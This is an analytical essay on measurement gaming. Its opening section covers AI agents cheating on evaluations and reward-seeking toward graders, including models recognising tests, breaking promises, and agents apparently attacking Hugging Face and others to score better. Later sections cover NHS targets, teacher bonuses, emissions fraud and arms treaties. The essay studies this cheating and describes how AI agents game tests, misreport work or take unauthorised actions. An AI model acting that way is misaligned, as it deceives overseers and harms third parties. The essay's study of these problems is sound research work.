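Greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to more cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they are also among those that cheated least. Developers evidently have a good deal of influence over the rate, since it varies widely between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. But these models differ in many ways at once, so the ranking can't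 show which engineering choices were responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating sometimes attempted it, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI infers that training methods strongly affect the rate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%.

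Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's models. The pattern was the same on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, but there the exception was Anthropic's models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. If a law linked capability to cheating, the results would probably be more consistent.

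Gray Swan's figures are also less precise than they look. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the exact order of the leading models is uncertain, although the gap between 4% and 63% clearly isn't due to chance. Anthropic cautions that a difference between models in its own audits might partly reflect a failure to find the set-up that would make the better-behaved model misbehave.

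An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A company that used agents only for work like that scenario would have a serious problem, while most others would have none. METR's results for o3 were uneven in this way. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer can see where the cheating is concentrated.

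### When the cheating score becomes a target

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). He wants the score to become a target, but it is also a proxy. Customers and the public want agents that work honestly everywhere, and Gray Swan can measure only whether they do so in 25 scenarios.

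Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It also pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, although Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Keeping items private protects well against developers who would train on the test itself, but less well against those who write similar scenarios and train on them, perhaps in a sincere attempt to fix the problem.

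*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes several ways Anthropic tried to improve the behaviour of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, even though the model itself faced no dilemma during that training. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

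Two companies could therefore cut their cheating scores by the same amount, even if one changed its model's behavior in general and the other changed it only in situations that resemble the test. Neither company would have to be dishonest for this to happen. A very different kind of audit could reveal the difference, provided that developers had not trained on anything like it. Gray Swan could also replace its scenarios regularly, as schools do with exam questions, although scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

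### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also behave well in a test because it predicts that good behaviour will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study this possibility, which they call *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

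1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. One example is whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference to the program.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents where the two preferences were the other way round.
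3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the results.

For a given style, the measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second copy 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither preference would have a gap near zero, and one that favoured the users' preference would have a negative gap. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models respond, so the models have no behaviour to copy.

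An earlier version of the method changed only one party's preference at a time. That didn't work, because a model that learns what the grader rewards may reasonably infer that users want the same thing. As a basic check of the new version, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which was which.

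They then tested o3 at several stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. They also gave the model a more serious choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. In these documents, the grader's opponent was OpenAI's leadership.

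| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks made little difference. Most of the gap comes from the fall to 9% when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. That fall is encouraging in that it shows the behaviour could change a great deal. But the model kept its promises because of a belief about grading, and might stop if that belief changed.

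Training a model to cheat also made it more of a reward-seeker. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, this training raised the average gap from 33 points to 86. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller effect for a second model, Kimi K2.5.

These experiments don't show how the finished version of o3 behaves, because OpenAI gives its models safety training before release. They mostly concern coding, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one side. More generally, the researchers worry that if developers train a reward-seeking model to stop misbehaving, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. It would then pass similar tests without having changed in the way the developers hoped.

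In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical framework that could explain why reward-seeking grows. They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

In a simplified example, each round of training in an environment adds 1% to the weight of every strategy that works there. A habit that works in only one environment starts out 10,000 times as likely as the general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards. If a developer runs 1,000 rounds in that one environment, both weights grow at the same rate and the habit keeps its lead. If the developer instead divides the 1,000 rounds equally among 100 environments, the habit works in only ten rounds and its weight grows by about 10%. The general strategy works in every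 round, so its weight grows about 21,000-fold and it ends up nearly twice as likely as the habit.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same question, suggests that more varied training can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking. Each tenfold cut in that probability can be offset by multiplying the variety of the training by a roughly constant factor.

This is a problem because varied training is the usual remedy for narrow habits. However, like reward-seeking, doing what the user intends is a general strategy, and it succeeds wherever the grader rewards what the user intended. Variety favours both strategies over narrow habits, but neither over the other. Which one a model learns depends on how often the grader's rewards differ from what the user intended during training, because only reward-seeking earns the reward when they do. Varied training with accurate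 graders should therefore be much safer than equally varied training with inaccurate ones, although even accurate graders would not penalise a model for seeking reward.

### Whether better behaviour carries over

OpenAI has reported broader success with training that targets good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and scores improved on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended to subjects the training had not covered and persisted when testers tried to undermine them.

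Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, since training could generalise well in one carefully designed project and badly in many others. Kutasov and colleagues saw both outcomes within one set of experiments. But benchmarks may overstate the successes. Dozens of benchmarks can share a weakness, as reward models in an ensemble can, and a model that does well because it recognises tests might do well on all of them. OpenAI found that by the end of capability training, some models reasoned about testing at such length that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was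 being tested.

Agents that behave well alone may also start cheating when they see other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when that cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer's rejection, 34% of agents cheated. On a new task with no examples in view, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

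In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Correcting each agent separately may therefore not prevent cheating when many of them work together. Removing failed attempts to cheat from the shared record, as well as rejecting them, would probably help, but the experiments don't show how much.

### A fixable fault or a moving one

The optimistic reading is that cheating is a fault in training that developers have begun to fix. Gray Swan found the lowest cheating rates in recent, highly capable models, and newer models from Anthropic and Google do much better than some of their predecessors. In AISI's tests, training methods matter more than capability, and at least some kinds of training improve behaviour well outside the cases they cover. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep reducing cheating, because customers don't want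 agents that only pretend to finish the job.

The pessimistic reading is that the failures are moving to tasks that are harder to do and harder to check. A falling rate of cheating on a fixed test is consistent with this. Suppose a model cheats half the time when it can't do a task honestly, and never otherwise. If it can do 80% of the tasks in a test, it will cheat in 10% of runs. A more capable model with the same tendency might be able to do 98% of them and would cheat in only 1% of runs. If its developer then gave it harder work, of which it could do 40%, the rate would rise to 30%, even though its tendency to cheat hadn't changed.

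Some evidence supports this pattern. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes resumed cheating on harder versions, and METR found something similar in 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time on tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The most persistent cheating attempt that AISI describes was on a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

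AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found more unauthorised activity by that model than by earlier OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off. Gray Swan's lowest score belongs to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results don't contradict each other. But they are a reason not to assume that a low rate on ordinary tasks will hold in specialised ones.

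The optimistic reading has more support for ordinary tasks that testers can check. Neither reading has much direct evidence about work that nobody can check, because testers can't count cheating they can't reliably recognise. Testers could get closer to such evidence by reporting how often a model cheats on tasks it can't do honestly, and by making those tasks gradually harder. If newer models still cheated less, greater ability could not be the explanation. Testers could also give models difficult problems whose answers experts know but reviewers don't, then see whether the reviewers notice any cheating.

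Even a real fall in the cheating rate might not reduce the harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so companies that replaced Gemini with Astra and gave it 78 times as much work would have about as many cases as before. AISI points out that each case could also do more damage as models become more capable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also attacked several other victims, apparently to do better on a test. An agent that cheats once in 125 runs is probably good enough to draft code that a programmer will review, but not to run unsupervised where one such attack would be intolerable.

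## Do targets for hospitals, schools and firms do more good than harm?

Hospitals and schools have worked under targets for long enough that researchers have sometimes been able to measure the goal as well as the score. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood argue in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that when a hospital reports meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell from the score alone which of four things has happened. The hospital may have done well in every respect, met the target by neglecting work that nobody measures, met it in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and hidden the fact.

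### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

In 2000 the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency admission to hospitals in England. The limit started at 18 months and fell every year, reaching six months at the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Researchers could compare England with Scotland, which had just gained control of its own health service. Scotland guaranteed admission within 12 months but did not publish figures for individual hospitals or impose sanctions.

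Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in waiting times in Scotland from the change in England to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. By this measure, the English targets policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about a fifth, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%. The effect shrank but did not disappear when they allowed for differences in spending or staffing.

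The Scottish figures need careful reading because they left many people out. Scottish hospitals gave a special code to some patients, such as those who had turned down an admission date or whose condition was a low priority, and the published statistics excluded anyone with a code. In December 2002 that was 28% of everyone waiting. Scotland kept its 12-month guarantee on the published figures, but not when the coded patients were included. On that fuller count, more than 10% of patients were still waiting over nine months in early 2004. So a target without sanctions doesn't guarantee honest reporting.

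*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), a second paper by the same team, examined whether the policy did harm. It found that the policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days, but lengthened the shortest waits by about a day. English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients than they would have on the Scottish trend. They didn't send these patients home sooner or treat fewer emergencies. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7%, and deaths after heart attacks also fell.

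The targets probably did not cause the fall in deaths. If they had, deaths should have changed most in the English hospitals under the greatest pressure, but the researchers found no such pattern. The safer conclusion is that shorter waits did not lead to more deaths among the patients hospitals treated.

There was some gaming. The researchers measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its patients who would exceed the maximum wait unless treated within three months. Each quarter, a hospital near the top of the range would admit about 400 more patients than one near the bottom. It would also remove about 180 more from the list and suspend about 70 more, whose waiting time then stopped counting.

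Hospitals can properly remove patients who die, recover or get treatment elsewhere. Propper and colleagues conclude that the extra removals were either justified or too few to affect patients' health overall. But they acknowledge that their measures cover only people who were admitted to hospital. Any patients who were wrongly removed and never treated would be missing from the figures. Even if all 250 extra removals and suspensions were improper, the 400 extra admissions outnumber them, although a person who loses an operation may lose more than another gains by having one sooner.

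### Four hours in the emergency department

From 2004, English hospitals also had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later relaxed this to 95%. Every hospital in England got the target at the same time, and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before then, so there was no comparison group and no baseline.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, got round this by studying the minutes on either side of the deadline. Without a target, the number of patients leaving at each minute should follow a smooth curve. The English data show a huge spike in departures just before four hours and a shortage afterwards. They estimated the smooth curve from patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, and treated deviations from it as the effect of the target. They then compared the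 death rate among patients who left shortly before the deadline with the rate expected if the target had changed only which patients left then.

The four-hour target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by about 3%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers work, equates this to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

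Hospitals gamed this target as well. It raised the share of affected patients admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, but the additional patients got hardly any treatment there. Staff seem to have moved them mainly to meet the time limit. Because the government pays hospitals for each admission, the cost of inpatient care rose by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target cost $43,000 for each year of life saved, about the most that the NHS usually pays.

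The evidence suggests that the extra admissions did not save the lives, so the benefit to patients probably did not come from the gaming. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer of these extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

This result relies on more assumptions than the comparison with Scotland. The most important is that staff didn't choose healthier patients to hurry through. The researchers found no sign of this in patients' ages or in how many came by ambulance. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories than the others, but that would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The method would also miss any harm to patients who left within three hours, for example if doctors neglected them to deal with someone close to the deadline. Several checks found no evidence of that.

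### Harm that a mortality study would miss

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) criticises the assumption behind these targets that a measured part of a service can represent the whole. In the best-known case, Bristol Eye Hospital had a target for new patients' first appointments but none for follow-ups. It met the target by delaying and cancelling follow-ups, and as a result at least 25 people lost sight over two years, a harm that death statistics would not show.

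Other cases are less serious. By 2005 family doctors had a target to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. According to the essay *Performance targets*, many stopped taking bookings more than two or three days ahead, which met the target but was a nuisance for anyone who wanted to plan. Ambulance services across the United Kingdom shared a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) explain in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that only England made it part of a public ranking. English services reported large improvements, but inspectors found that about a third of the services had altered some of their recorded response times.

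These cases show that targets sometimes did real harm, but they don't show how often. The studies by Propper and colleagues and by Gruber and colleagues covered whole populations of patients, so they are better evidence of whether targets did more good than harm overall, at least for outcomes as severe as death.

### NHS targets in 2025 and 2026

The four-hour target still exists, but hospitals rarely meet it. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the NHS last met it nationally in 2013–14, and that only 74.9% of patients left A&E within four hours in 2025–26. The share waiting 12 hours or more has risen from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10%. People who wait that long are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, although some of the difference may be because sicker patients wait longer.

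Since 2023 NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets, including 78% for March 2026 and 85% by 2028–29. A hospital can get much of the way to 78% with patients who need only quick treatment before going home. Minor injury units see about 96% of patients within four hours, compared with 61% at major emergency departments. The target also gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has waited four hours. Homerton Hospital in London beat the 78% standard in 2025–26 with 81.7%, yet 972 of its patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed, according to Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick*.

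NHS England has also tried paying for results. It offered hospital trusts £150 million for buildings and equipment, and some of the prizes depended on a single month, March 2025. *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025), an analysis for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, describes a trust that raised its four-hour figure from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March. The figure then fell more steeply than any other winner's. Three trusts that had climbed into the top ten dropped out again in April.

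These sudden rises and falls look like gaming, or at least an unsustainable burst of effort. But the scheme had little visible effect nationally. Performance across England rose by 1.6 percentage points between February and March, about half the rise a year earlier, under a previous scheme. Performance often rises as winter ends, and there is no comparison group because the scheme was open to trusts across England. NHS England ran another version in March 2026, with £80 million on offer. RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026) reports that the national figure reached 77.1%, just short of the target, while more than 135,000 people waited 12 hours or longer.

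The NHS had five interim targets for planned treatment in March 2026. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) finds that it met only the headline target, for 65% of waits to be under 18 weeks. The result was 65.3%, up from 59.8% a year earlier. According to HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, experts attributed most of the improvement in March to a record number of unreported removals from the waiting list.

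An unreported removal occurs when a patient disappears from the list although no hospital has reported the case as completed. Statisticians calculate the number by subtraction. If a list starts the month with 1,000 cases, 200 are added, hospitals report 180 as completed and the list ends with 990, there must have been 30 unreported removals. In 2025–26, 3.18 million of 21.8 million removals were unreported, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

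The official defence is reasonable but incomplete. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) points out that these removals made up an even larger share of the total before the pandemic. Many are patients whose treatment a hospital recorded too late for the monthly return. Among cases with a recorded reason, 49% of patients had started treatment, almost the same share as for reported cases. But only 113,000 cases in 2025, roughly one in 28, have a recorded reason, and these may not be typical.

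The government also pays hospitals to remove cases that should no longer be on their waiting lists. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a dossier from an opposition MP, quotes ministers as saying that hospitals received £33 for each case they closed above an agreed baseline, and that the exercise cost £32.5 million in 2025–26. At £33 each, that would pay for nearly a million cases. Ministers also said that the health department doesn't centrally hold the number of cases hospitals removed this way. Paying for accurate lists is sensible, but this scheme rewards every extra closure, whether or not it was correct, and is hard to audit without a count.

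The share of the improvement that comes from removals depends on how the improvement is measured. A study for the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust, two health think tanks, concluded that most of the fall in the waiting list did not come from increased clinical activity, HSJ reports. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* calculates that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 if removals had stayed at their earlier level, which makes them responsible for two-thirds of the fall. It also attributes only 17% of the change to removals, but there the change is the whole swing from a growing list to a shrinking one. Both figures can be right, so a minister and an opponent could each quote one honestly.

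In April the list grew again and progress on 18-week waits stalled, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026). Some of the March effort went into extra evening and weekend clinics, which are hard to keep up but do treat people. Nobody has yet evaluated these targets as Propper and colleagues evaluated the earlier ones, and doing so would be harder now because no similar country offers such a clean comparison.

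### Teachers' bonuses in India and Kenya

In education, two randomised trials of similar ideas gave opposite results. One took place in 500 government-run rural schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh (J-PAL, *Teacher Performance Pay in Andhra Pradesh, India*). Some schools offered teachers bonuses for improving test scores, some got extra resources instead, and some got neither. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found that after two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. The maths gain would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 61st percentile.

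*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, describes the Kenyan trial, which covered 100 primary schools. Half of the schools could win prizes for their teachers based on district exam results.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A bonus that grew with pupils' improvement | Prizes for the top-scoring and most improved schools |
| Rewarded tests | Scores rose | Scores rose |
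| Other evidence of learning | Gains on questions that tested understanding, and in subjects with no bonus | No gain on exams that didn't count towards the prizes |
| Teachers' attendance | No improvement | No improvement |
| What teachers did more of | Extra classes, homework and practice tests | Exam preparation sessions |

In India, pupils also improved in science and social studies, so teachers probably did more than coach them for the test. The researchers also found no sign of gaming. PDEL's *Teacher performance pay* adds that pupils were no more likely to leave the bonus schools, as they might have been if teachers had pushed out weak pupils, and that the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as the extra resources. In Kenya, by contrast, the prizes improved the measured results but not the underlying goal.

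The tests are a more likely reason for the difference than the size of the reward, which was worth a few per cent of a year's pay in both countries. In India, researchers commissioned tests that included unfamiliar questions, and outside staff ran them. In Kenya, schools competed on the ordinary district exams, which were probably easier to prepare for by drilling.

The form of the reward may also have mattered. Indian teachers earned more for each further improvement, whereas Kenyan teachers shared a prize that depended on how their colleagues and rival schools performed. The Indian trial partly supports this explanation, because bonuses for individual teachers and for whole schools worked equally well in the first year, but the individual ones worked better over two years. Still, the two trials differed in many other ways, and nobody has run the Kenyan scheme with the Indian tests.

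Teachers can also cheat. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test results from Chicago's public schools for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely string of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when more depended on the results. They later helped the city retest some classes under supervision. Pupils of the suspected cheats lost most of their gains, while pupils who had made large gains without suspicious answers kept them, which cleared their teachers. The retest couldn't show how much the honest classes had learned beyond the test, because coaching leaves no suspicious answers.

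### Whether better measurement repairs a target

China's air-quality figures offer a cleaner test of what happens when officials with a target to meet lose control of the measurements. Local officials were under pressure to report clean air, and they also ran the monitoring stations. Starting in 2013, the central government installed automatic monitors that sent it readings directly. Cities switched to the new monitors on different dates, so *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, could compare each city's figures just before and just after its switch.

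Reported concentrations of fine dust (PM10) rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed up. Satellite images showed no similar jump, so the air had not changed and the old figures had been about a quarter too low. Online searches for masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old numbers.

The fix kept working for as long as the researchers tracked it, but it didn't end the gaming. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of some monitors with cotton gauze, and a court later convicted them. Tampering with a sealed machine is riskier than writing down a lower number, and it leaves evidence. China's air became much cleaner over the following decade, although the monitors were only one part of a large campaign against pollution.

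Volkswagen's fraud exploited a flaw in the emissions test itself. Regulators measured cars' exhaust in a laboratory, following a fixed routine. The company's diesel cars had software that recognised the routine from clues such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University came across the discrepancy when they used portable equipment to measure emissions while driving. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

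The European Union responded by requiring road tests, starting with new models in 2017. A car's software can't easily distinguish such a test from ordinary driving, and measurements of passing traffic have since shown that newer diesels emit far less nitrogen oxide than the previous generation. But a car's official carbon dioxide figure still comes from the laboratory. In 2024 the European Commission reported that new petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide in use than their official figures, and that plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures.

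### What the successful targets had in common

The English waiting-time targets measured something patients directly cared about. A hospital that actually shortens a dangerous wait has helped the patient, even if its manager cared only about the target. An exam mark is worth much less to a pupil who has learned nothing, so exams need more protection against gaming. The Indian trial provided some protection by using unfamiliar questions and outside examiners.

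The hospitals of the early 2000s were also able to do what the government asked. Their budgets were growing, and they had several years' notice of each tighter limit, so they had time to reorganise. Emergency departments today have more staff than in 2021, but the wards they admit patients to are 92% full. In April 2026, patients well enough to leave took up 14.7% of bed days. Emergency doctors can't discharge those patients, so putting more pressure on their department won't free the beds. A prize for one good month is particularly likely to produce an improvement that lasts only that month.

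None of these conditions is certain, because they come from comparing a handful of studies that also differ in other ways. Of these studies, only the trial in Andhra Pradesh deliberately varied the design of the reward, and it only compared paying teachers individually with paying them as a group.

The cases studied are also unusual, because researchers can compare a target with its goal only if someone can eventually measure the goal, through death records, a second exam or a satellite. In such cases a regulator can also discover that a target is failing and correct it, as China did. There are no comparable studies of whether targets make scientists less original or nurses less kind, and targets may well do worse in those areas because nobody would notice the damage. But the press reports fraud, so the best-known cases probably make it seem more common than it is. The evidence is therefore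 strongest for targets like the English limits on waiting, where the measure is close to the goal and independent records can expose the harm, and it is of little use for judging other targets.

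## Can rival firms and states stop chasing a failing measure?

When a hospital target goes wrong, the government that set it can change it, but rival companies or countries usually have nobody above them who can change the measure they compete on. They may all know that the measure no longer means much and still be afraid to ignore it. Advice to stop optimising in time, such as Maier and colleagues' principled limit, then depends on whether the rivals can stop together.

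### Why neither rival stops first

Suppose two companies sell chatbots, and customers choose between them by their scores on a public test. The customers spend $10 million a month in total. Both companies have reached the point where a higher score no longer means a better product. Each can *hold* its score where it is or *push* it higher by training for the test, which costs $2 million a month and makes its chatbot slightly worse. If both do the same, they split the revenue equally. If only one pushes, it gets $9 million of the revenue. The table gives each company's monthly profit in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit first.

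| | Second company holds | Second company pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds | 5 and 5 | 1 and 7 |
| First company pushes | 7 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

Whatever the second company does, the first earns 2 more by pushing. The second company is in the same position, so both push and earn 3 each when they could have earned 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the companies that the score has become meaningless won't help, because they already know, but telling the customers might.

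An inspector who can impose fines could also solve the problem, even without catching every offence. Pushing gains a company $2 million, so if the inspector catches one case in four, any fine above $8 million makes pushing unprofitable on average.

Nobody can fine rival states, but they deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Suppose each state holds back from chasing the measure until it discovers that the other has chased it, and then chases it forever. If a cheat gains 2 a month until it is discovered and loses 2 a month from then on, cheating is not worthwhile when there is at least a 50% chance that the rivalry will still be going at the time of discovery. If the rivalry has a 90% chance of surviving each month, the threat deters cheating that takes six months to discover, but not cheating that takes seven. Better verification helps by exposing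 cheating sooner. The threat is weakest when a short lead could settle the contest for good, because the contest may be over before the other state can retaliate.

Some rivalries are easier to restrain than this. If pushing is dangerous for the company that does it, a company that pushes alone might earn 4 instead of 7. Each company would then prefer to hold as long as the other did, and no punishment would be necessary. But each would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would hold, because a company that holds alone still earns only 1.

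### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam measured progress largely by the number of enemy soldiers their units killed. They hoped to reach a "crossover point", where the enemy was losing troops faster than it could replace them and would have to give up the war. They ultimately wanted a South Vietnam that could survive.

American officers in Vietnam competed on this measure because their promotion could depend on their unit's count of enemy dead. Some inflated their figures, and some units counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. An officer who reported honestly could lose out to rivals who didn't, like a company that holds back alone. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later concluded that there might have been 5,000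 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

Honest body counts wouldn't have made the strategy work. Pentagon analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could limit its losses to a sustainable rate. Comparing the body count with the number of captured weapons was an obvious check, but the division's commander was still promoted.

For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% said that body counts were often inflated. The army eventually dealt with this by giving up the measure. "We don't do body counts," General Tommy Franks said in 2002, during the war in Afghanistan, though American officials have sometimes quoted enemy deaths since.

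### Ships built up to the limit

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end a battleship race that was becoming ruinously expensive. The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and capped each country's total battleship tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build.

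The battleship limits worked well. The signatories scrapped many ships and built hardly any new battleships for over a decade. The competition moved to cruisers, and the 10,000-ton maximum became the normal size. Some designers exceeded it, and Italy's Zara class was more than 1,000 tons over. Japan designed a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons because the treaty didn't count carriers under 10,000 tons.

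A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed the carrier loophole and limited each country's total cruiser tonnage, setting separate limits for cruisers with larger and smaller guns. Japan then built four cruisers with the largest guns allowed in the smaller category, on mountings that could also take 8-inch guns. It fitted the 8-inch guns after it left the treaty system.

This is roughly what the model predicts. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so rivals would notice an extra one in time to respond. An extra thousand tons inside a hull is much harder to detect, and the treaties provided for no inspections. The changes made in 1930 improved the measure, but they couldn't keep Japan in an agreement it no longer thought was worth having. Japan had come to resent its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936.

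### Missile launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. The two governments wanted to limit the nuclear threat each faced and reduce the temptation to strike first. They counted silos and submarine tubes because these were visible to satellites. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

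Satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. The American Minuteman III carried three, each with its own target, and the largest Soviet missiles later carried up to ten. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled and the Soviet number more than tripled. Putting several warheads on each missile made striking first more tempting. If it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos, which may hold a total of fifty warheads.

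The agreement didn't cause the growth in warheads, since the United States had started deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970 and was reluctant to bargain away its lead. Launchers were a poor measure from the start, so this was mainly what John and colleagues call an open failure. The American lead lasted only a few years. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would be like.

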